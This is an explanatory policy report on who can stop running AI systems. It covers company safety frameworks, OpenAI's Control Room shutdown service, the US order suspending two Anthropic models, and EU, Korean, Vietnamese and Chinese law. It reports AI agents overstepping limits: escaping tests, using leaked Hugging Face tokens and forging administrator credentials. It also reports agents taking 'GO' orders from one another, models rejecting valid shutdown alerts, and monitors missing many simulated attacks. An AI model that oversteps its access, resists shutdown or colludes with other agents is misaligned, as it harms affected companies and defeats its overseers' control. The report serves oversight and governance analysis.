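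### Should anyone be able to raise the alarm?

One reason to let anyone raise an alarm is that the evidence is scattered, and nobody can know in advance whether the clerk, the supplier or the cloud provider will notice the purchasing agent's conduct. The reason to let only a few people order a stop is that a mistaken stop could halt a factory's deliveries or cut off a service that thousands of people use, whereas a mistaken warning takes some of a reviewer's time.

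Some workplaces let anyone order the stop itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the production line and nobody may punish them for it. Before a rocket launch, a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. In both cases, the person who objects is at their post and knows the work, and a pause is usually safe. But an outsider who distrusts an agent that manages a hospital's supplies may not know what else would stop if it were shut down.

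A right to warn doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, as the escalator death near Boston showed. That case was unusual, since Perez also cites research in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. But people can recognise a fight much more easily than an unexplained permission change.

Officials may instead receive too many warnings and miss the one that matters. The EU's complaint forms reduce the number by asking for a name and a detailed account, but insiders, who risk their jobs, can stay anonymous. This is a sensible compromise, although it may silence a supplier's clerk who fears losing a customer.

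A more serious problem is that a warning can reach someone with the power to stop a system and still achieve nothing, as happened with OpenAI's alert in June. More warnings to the same staff might not have changed their minds. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record each challenge before the decision is made, and record the name of anyone who overrides it. They would let only an outside supervisor learn who made the challenge. Whoever receives a warning should also have to answer it by a fixed date, and serious warnings should go to a second recipient outside the company. Following these steps for every false alarm would take time, so they should probably apply only to warnings from people with direct evidence.

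Reserving stops for a few people also makes sense only when the stop would reach someone else's systems. Hugging Face would have lost time in July if it had needed an official's permission to lock the agents out of its own systems.

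## What can developers and cloud providers stop on their own?

A company can stop what runs on its own systems without anyone's permission, and its contracts may also let it cut off a customer. Private firms, platforms and cloud providers made 110 of the 241 stops that Perez counted, slightly more than agencies and courts together. How much a company can stop depends on what it controls. For an AI agent, the main things to control are the model's weights, the accounts through which customers reach the model, the agent's tools and credentials, and the underlying computers.

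### Weights, accounts, credentials and computers

The developer usually owns the weights. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Withdrawing a model's weights stops every agent that depends on them, including those doing nothing wrong.

A developer that sells access to its model can also close a customer's account. In the manufacturer's case, the customer may be the software firm that built the purchasing agent, and closing that firm's account would also halt the agents of every other business the firm serves. To cut off only some users, the developer must know who they are. When the US government told Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

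The deployer controls the tools and the credentials it has issued. Goryachev (2026) points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that a company running an agent on somebody else's model has shutdown authority only over its own integration. It can revoke the agent's passwords and take it offline, but the provider remains responsible for the model's behaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. MuleSoft, which sells the product, claims that a stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

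A deployer also can't cancel credentials that somebody else issued. On 10 July, OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shared them with one another. OpenAI could stop its agents from using the tokens, but only Hugging Face or the account holders could cancel them.

The cloud provider owns the computers, and cloud contracts commonly let it suspend a customer whose use breaks its rules or threatens other systems. But it mostly sees processor use and payments, and the purchasing agent's rental was in the firm's name and paid for, so the provider would have little reason to act. Large AI systems also run across many machines, so switching off one machine would not stop them. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that work only with a valid licence. This would add a hardware control beneath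 all the others, provided that countries with access to the chips coordinated and engineers made today's versions more resistant to tampering. Whoever issued the licences would also gain great power over other people's computing.

Two of the four points disappear when a developer publishes the weights. The developer cannot recall a copy from someone else's computer, and the person running that copy needs no account. A licence may give the developer grounds to sue, but not a way to switch the copy off. That leaves the deployer, the cloud provider and whoever runs the services that the agent tries to use. Running a model independently of its developer has advantages, as Hugging Face found when it used an open-weight model to investigate the attack. But OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of those behind the attack soon, so a plan that relies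 on the developer will cover fewer dangerous systems over time.

### Who decides inside the company

Developers publish frameworks for judging whether a model is safe enough to build or release, but these frameworks give much less detail about who halts a model that is already running.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026 version), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with an oversight role. The board and the trust must approve the assessment themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because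 a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

The policy used to contain a firmer brake. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The rewrite of February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic now commits to delay development and deployment in two situations:

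- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

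A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic says it made the change because pausing alone could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, and a pledge that a company expects to break is not worth much. But the new commitments depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack, and Anthropic judges that evidence itself. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion of the rewrite on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to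 pause whenever it thinks fit, but that was never in doubt and doesn't reassure outsiders as a duty to pause might.

For a power-seeking agent, the pledge's trigger matters more than its wording. Both duties depend on how capable the model is and what competitors are doing, so an agent that widens its own permissions triggers neither. The policy also has no procedure for halting a model in use. It names no after-hours contact, sets no time limit and has no rule for restarting.

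OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also starts from capabilities. It tracks three areas in which new abilities could cause severe harm. When OpenAI introduced this version, it placed autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, which would greatly help a system seeking power, among "research categories" that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The framework's thresholds can also be hard to apply. After the July attack, Fortune (2026) reported that one of them requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which left room to dispute whether OpenAI's agents had crossed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company has since acknowledged that the framework no longer fits the systems it builds and is rewriting it.

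OpenAI covers how to halt a running model in a separate document, its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In August the company was still working out who could pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Staff who receive a severe alert can already end the experiment that triggered it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety.

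The frameworks therefore generally provide for delay rather than interruption, although OpenAI has begun to provide for interruption elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that any company's answer to who can stop a system should contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI has published response times and has stopped things in practice, but it refers to "responders" and "teams" rather than named people. Anthropic's policy identifies the responsible posts but includes no response time or record of a tested stop.

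### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice within three months. In August it announced that it had halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes it to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the framework's "critical" level for hacking. The company moved staff to security and alignment work, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

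The second pause followed an incident in September, when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models until 1 October and resumed with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company also held back a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

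OpenAI has described its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other labs apply similar standards. Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

These decisions are good evidence that developers will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety, even when no law requires it. They are weaker evidence that developers would stop an agent already in use. Customers don't yet depend on a model that is in training or unreleased, so a pause mostly hurts the developer. Stopping a model that thousands of firms rely on would harm those firms, and a company could cite that harm as a respectable reason to wait.

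OpenAI's two pauses also came after its agents had got out, but they gave the company time to repair its systems.

### Automatic shutdown

OpenAI wants some future shutdowns to happen without a human decision. Its August post on the incident described monitoring systems with graded responses and said the end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It repeated this aim on 2 September in its reply to members of Congress.

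The procedure it described at the time still relied on people. Monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore run for up to an hour even if everyone follows the rules. Goryachev notes that the second 30-minute limit covers checking the alert, not completing the shutdown.

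The July attack was sometimes faster than that. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the agents obtained a Hugging Face server's internal configuration. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had posted live company credentials on their message board. A responder who took the full half-hour to check an alert about the server would have been too late to stop the agents from posting the credentials.

OpenAI says its new monitors would have raised an alert much earlier. When it replayed the recorded activity through them, they did so about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had already used findings from its investigation to improve their detection of this sort of behaviour.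 In the September incident, which was a fairer trial, the monitors flagged the model's escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In June, by contrast, a person had looked at the alert and let the test continue.

OpenAI has since built a central service called Control Room, which brings the aim closer. As The Insider describes it, each research task has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must ask Control Room for permission before it produces an answer. Once a person or an AI monitor stops the task, Control Room refuses these requests. Output stops within 35 seconds of the decision, with a delay because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, every request is refused until it works again.

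Refusing by default suits research. In July, agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and carried on afterwards, whereas agents that overloaded Control Room would cut themselves off. Refusing by default would be much riskier in a product, because one technical fault could stop every customer's agents at once. A company that applies the same design to hospitals or factories will need something to take over the work if the agents stop.

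Stopping a model also depends on the monitor detecting the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic, in work on its February 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6, tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The attacks were deliberately hard, and the monitoring may have improved since. METR later spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has patched. OpenAI's approach has a further difficulty because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its actions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. But OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models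 become more capable.

The best argument for an automatic trigger is that people set it before they are under pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to the rule by which stock exchanges halt trading after prices move by a fixed amount. Anyone can check whether prices have fallen by 7%, but deciding whether an agent's new permission is a power grab or a reasonable way to finish its job takes judgement, which OpenAI leaves to another model. Automatic stops therefore make most sense for acts that are easy to define, such as reaching the internet from a sealed test or creating an administrator account. A person should review ambiguous cases, preferably while the agent's permissions are suspended.

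### Whose order should the agent obey?

Developers also try to make models accept being stopped. Microsoft AI's draft code, like Anthropic's rules, bans its models from resisting shutdown. It also says that they must never adopt goals that nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. The company opened the draft for six weeks of public comment on 14 September. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such rules do not settle which person is responsible if nobody uses the shutdown switch.

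The July agents had a different problem, which was that they took orders from one another. One agent posted a message asking the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face, and others waited for its permission to continue. Another agent had paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. When a fellow agent wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. These agents readily obeyed orders to stop and to resume from agents that had no right to give them. Some other agents left the board when they saw what the others were doing.

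OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and rewarding them for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. The second change addresses a cause of the attack. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. But the models in the SysAdmin tests rejected valid shutdown alerts because they doubted the sender, and training models to be more suspicious could make this worse.

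An external switch like Control Room avoids the dilemma because it cuts off the model's output without needing the model's cooperation. Somebody must still authenticate an order to stop, because anyone who could forge one could halt a competitor's research or a hospital's supplies. Forged orders to restart are even more dangerous. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key from an internal service and used it to forge administrator credentials. If OpenAI's off switch had accepted credentials from that service, the agents might have switched themselves back on. It would be reasonable to require more proof for a restart than for a stop, at least in research, where an unnecessary pause does little harm.

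### Speed and self-interest

The case for leaving stops to the developer is strong. The developer has the logs, knows which runs use which model, and can act in seconds without first explaining the problem to an official.

The case against is that a developer loses money by stopping a system, and sometimes by maintaining the ability to stop it. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That spending shows OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but a competitor could save money by monitoring less. Investment creates greater pressure not to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Pausing a training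 run is very expensive for a company with commitments on that scale.

Commercial interest does not always win, as the 2026 pauses show. It is more likely to influence close calls, when an alert might be harmless or a repair might be good enough. OpenAI's decisions to let its tests continue in June and to restart them in July were close calls. There is no evidence that money influenced either decision, and the staff seem mainly to have misunderstood what they were looking at. That is hardly more reassuring, because the main reason to trust developers to stop their own systems is that they know more about them than outsiders do.

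Outsiders also have trouble checking such decisions afterwards. Thirty-one members of Congress sent OpenAI more than 23 questions about the attack. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's reply described the planned automatic shutdown but did not include the incident logs. Representative Greg Casar, who co-led the request, called the company's unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning". OpenAI may have had good security reasons for withholding some of it, but Congress could not judge that from the reply.

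Anthropic's policy acknowledges that voluntary measures have limits. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough, most likely through governance that covers every frontier developer. This would address the problem of competitors saving money by monitoring their systems less. It would also make the decision to restart a system less dependent on the company paying for the idle computers.

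## What can governments order under existing law?

As far as the public record shows, a government order has taken frontier models offline only once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The department used export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from adversaries, because no American law on AI gave it the power to stop a model.

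### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. According to Perez, Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how well those filters worked, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), sets out both accounts. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past the filters. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that the government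 acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, a technique that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had received only verbal evidence of the technique, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic objected that such a finding should not be enough to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would block nearly every new frontier model. But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

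Outsiders can't tell who was right about the jailbreak, because the government disclosed no specific finding and Anthropic had a product to defend. Neither side claimed that the model had acted on its own. The government feared what people might do with Fable, so the June order is not an example of a government stopping a power-seeking system. The order is still relevant because officials facing such a system would probably start with the same laws.

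Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but it did not cover Fable 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter of 30 June, which said a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This restart was more careful than most because a small group got access first and everyone else waited for a specific repair, but the two sides had negotiated it, and no rule would require the same care next time.

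### Is using a model an export?

The department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. It does not publish them, and both Just Security and Rozenshtein had to infer the legal basis of this one.

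Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing written later in June, identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

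Both grounds also need an export of something the law controls, and there are three candidates:

- The model's weights fit the law best, Rozenshtein writes, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.
- Some of the model's answers might count, because the regulations cover information that is necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as hacking tools. This would justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not hold the dangerous answers back, which was the fact in dispute.
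- Access to the running model might itself be an export. The department had said otherwise about cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, provided that no underlying technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

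Rozenshtein concludes that the order had a plausible legal framework but rested on contested facts and no stated standard. He argues that Congress should set the standards and the procedure if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off as national-security assets. The best reply is that a dangerous capability can spread in hours, while writing a rule takes months. Mayer Brown notes that the department can act first with the available tools and still write narrower controls later. These points are a good defence of acting quickly, but they do not explain why the department kept its reasons secret after the models were offline.

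No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond the 2018 Act. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented Legion. A short stop is hard to test in court, even if it affects millions of people, because it may end before a judge can rule.

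Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Kessler said other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler said Commerce had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all companies.

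Export controls also have a basic weakness as a way to stop AI systems, though the scale of the June shutdown makes it hard to see. The order applied only to foreign nationals, so a company that could check its users' nationality could legally have kept the models running for every American. A similar order would not stop the manufacturer's purchasing agent from buying parts if the agent ran in Ohio with an all-American staff. Such an order would not have ended the July attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI's agents were running inside OpenAI's own tests, and barring foreign employees from the models might only have removed some of the people who could stop the agents.

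### Executive Order 14,409 and emergency powers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 ten days before the Commerce Department acted. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers frontier models before their release. It requires the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". It also requires several departments to design a voluntary framework through which developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

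By its express terms, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, and it has no procedure for halting a model already in use. It also leaves federal agencies' existing powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department could require a licence under export law without contradicting the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could miss models if major developers decline to join, if officials define coverage narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The framework would also exclude a power-seeking agent with modest hacking skills, such as one that quietly raises its own spending limit, because coverage depends only on how well a model can hack.

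The framework is still voluntary in law, but companies have had more reason to join since June. A developer that refuses has seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest, Perez reports. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

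Older emergency statutes might apply to a running AI model, although Congress did not write them for that purpose. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad can block transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. The president could use this power to stop an American cloud provider from serving a foreign customer whose agent was causing trouble. The power would be much harder to use against an American company's agent on American servers, and a developer would probably invoke the Act's exemption for informational materials.

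Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. The president could try to use it to disconnect a data centre from the network. But the models inside would keep running, all the data centre's other customers would lose their connections too, and the owner could dispute whether the statute applies.

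The government has more direct control over its own use of AI. The Department of Homeland Security can issue binding directives about the security of civilian federal systems, so it could order agencies to disconnect an agent, but it cannot use that power on a private manufacturer. The government can also stop buying a company's products. In February and March 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the administrative record behind those actions "slim". Even with a better record, such measures would take away a developer's customers but leave its models running for everyone else.

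American officials can cut off foreigners, networks and federal customers more easily than they can order a domestic company to stop a particular AI agent.

### The EU's four levels

The EU's AI Act is more detailed. It divides the power to stop an AI system among the company that provides it, the organisation that uses it, national authorities and the European Commission. Most of these provisions concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The purchasing agent would probably not qualify. But suppose the manufacturer also has an agent that screens job applicants, and it starts opening employees' payroll files.

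Article 14 requires the provider of the screening agent to build in a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets a person halt the agent in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, which is hard to define for an agent that may be halfway through changing a database. The button is for the people whom the manufacturer assigns to oversee the agent, and Perez points out that no public authority may press it or order anyone to.

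Under Article 26(5), the manufacturer, as the deployer, must suspend the agent if it has reason to think that using the agent according to the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the provider or distributor, and the national market surveillance authority. An HR manager who sees the agent reading payroll files may well have enough reason, since privacy is a fundamental right. But the provider writes the instructions, and the manufacturer cannot independently look for risks inside the system. Under Article 20, the provider must fix, withdraw, disable or recall the agent if it has reason to believe the agent breaches the Act.

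The national authority acts if the companies don't solve the problem. Under Article 79, it evaluates a system that appears risky and, if the system breaks the rules, tells the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to do so, the authority can itself ban or recall the system. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that follows all the rules but is still dangerous, and Article 83 covers missing paperwork, such as technical documentation. These powers mostly concern whether a product may be on the market, but they also apply to a system already in use, because the Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have.

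Fifteen working days is three weeks, while the recorded attack on Hugging Face lasted five days. The procedure, which the EU took from product-safety law, makes more sense for a product with a persistent defect.

The Commission oversees the general-purpose models underlying such systems. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision in his survey aimed at general-purpose models. However, the power is poorly suited to stopping one misbehaving agent because it applies to the whole model, and it may not cover a model that is still being tested and not yet on the market.

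A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act addresses power-seeking more directly, listing "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible causes of loss of control. Developers that sign the code promise to restrict or withdraw a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable.

Few of these provisions have much effect yet. In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

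| Provision | Who acts | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop function (Article 14) | Provider builds it, deployer's staff use it | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Provider | Postponed likewise |
| Suspension of use (Article 26(5)) | Deployer | Postponed likewise |
| Withdrawal or recall of a system (Articles 79 to 83) | National authority | In force since August 2026, with few high-risk duties to enforce so far |
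| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model (Article 93) | Commission | In force since August 2026 |

According to Perez, Articles 82 and 83 apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed companies' duties but left officials' powers in place. Until those duties apply, however, an authority can hardly find that the screening agent lacks a required stop function. It might argue that a system not yet subject to any duties automatically complies with the Act, and so falls under Article 82 if it is dangerous. A court might accept this, though the provider would surely contest it.

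Even when all its provisions apply, the Act will not produce a coordinated stop. Perez notes that it sets the order in which the parties must notify one another of a problem, but not the order in which they must act, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. Responsibility can also move to a company that is less able to help. If the manufacturer put its own name on the screening agent or substantially modified it, the manufacturer would become the provider. The original provider would owe the manufacturer information and technical access, but mainly to help it show compliance with the Act.

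### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has the law that most resembles an emergency stop. Since 2020, its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. This avoids the main weakness of the European duties to suspend, which is that they depend on the company's own view of the danger.

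But the Korean power has practical problems. The science minister can recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function but can't require it under this law, so an agency may ask a company to use one that doesn't exist. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it belongs to every central agency and no dedicated body prepares to use it. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, funds research into how an emergency shutdown might work. The funding is sensible, but it suggests that Korea created the power several years before it had the means to use it. The new Act also lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

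The Korean emergency power would not cover the purchasing agent, since an unauthorised cloud contract threatens nobody's life. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, covers more situations. Developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Government agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, and they don't have to wait for the company to fail first. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibility in any national law he examined.

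Those powers still apply only after an incident. Vietnam does let officials ask for a system to be suspended or shut down if they determine that it could cause serious harm. But this covers only systems that were already running when the law took effect, and only during a transitional period of 18 months for healthcare, education and finance and 12 months for other sectors, so the power should lapse by September 2027. A permanent version would be more useful against power-seeking, where the aim is to intervene before anyone gets hurt.

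China's rules give officials more ways to interrupt a service, but their main purpose is to control information. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. An agent that acquires extra permissions without producing illegal content might not trigger these provisions.

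Newer Chinese measures, in force since July 2026, cover services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. A provider that discovers a "major security threat" must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and must keep the relevant records. The duty to keep records is unusual. Investigators need these records to find out what went wrong, and a hurried shutdown can easily destroy them. Fines are small for a large technology company, at no more than 200,000 yuan even where the service has harmed someone's life or health. But regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which would cost it much more.

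### Seven instruments out of forty

Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding stop requirement, which he defines as a power to order a stop, a duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to stop. The seven are the EU's AI Act, the two Korean laws, the Vietnamese law, the two sets of Chinese measures, and California's AI Transparency Act.

The Californian law on labels that identify content as AI-generated shows how broad the category is. If a company licenses an AI system and changes it so that it can no longer add the labels, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the company must stop using the system. Everyone else can keep using it. Perez calls this the closest thing to a stop in American AI law.

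The figure of seven in 40 makes such requirements look slightly rarer than they are. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem and contain no stop requirement. Counting them as one entry would give seven in 28. Several other entries are voluntary standards and company policies, which could not have contained a binding requirement. Perez also left out laws that regulate older activities in which people now use AI, such as driving. California's suspension of Pony.ai's permit and the June order to Anthropic both relied on laws outside his survey, so a government may have more power than the survey implies.

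Of the seven instruments, only the EU's Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation, and in the EU private companies make that decision. The other four provide for stopping a service, a flow of content or one customer's use. No instrument in force covers the servers on which an agent runs, the processors or the power supply. If the purchasing agent's developer refused to cooperate, officials would therefore have no power under these laws to make the cloud provider shut down the rented servers.

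Many countries had no binding AI statute in July 2026. Perez lists Australia, Canada, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Their governments would have to rely on powers in other laws, as the Commerce Department did.

### Systems run from abroad

A government can most easily stop an AI system if the developer, the servers or the customers are in its territory. The June order cut off users in Toronto and Tokyo because Anthropic is an American company, and neither Canada nor Japan had any say. Canada could not have ordered Anthropic to restore access to the models, and it would have had just as much trouble getting them shut down.

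A government without authority over the developer can try to keep the system out. Under China's 2023 measures, if someone abroad offers a generative AI service in mainland China in breach of the rules, the national internet regulator notifies other bodies, which take technical measures against it. The EU can remove a foreign model from its market and fine the developer on its worldwide turnover, which gives any company that wants European customers a strong incentive to comply. But neither approach shuts down servers abroad. If an agent running on them breaks into European computers and its owner sells nothing in Europe, the owner has no European sales to lose, and the victims would have to shut the agent out of their own systems, as Hugging Face did.

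Export controls on chips can limit how many processors a foreign developer acquires, but Perez notes that they do not govern how anyone uses the processors afterwards.

Governments and companies have contained foreign software together before. After the Conficker worm began spreading between computers in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names volunteered to work together against it across many countries. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything", because members would have quit. Volunteers may be enough against a worm that every participant wants gone, but they would be less dependable if one of them were earning money from the system that the others wanted to stop.

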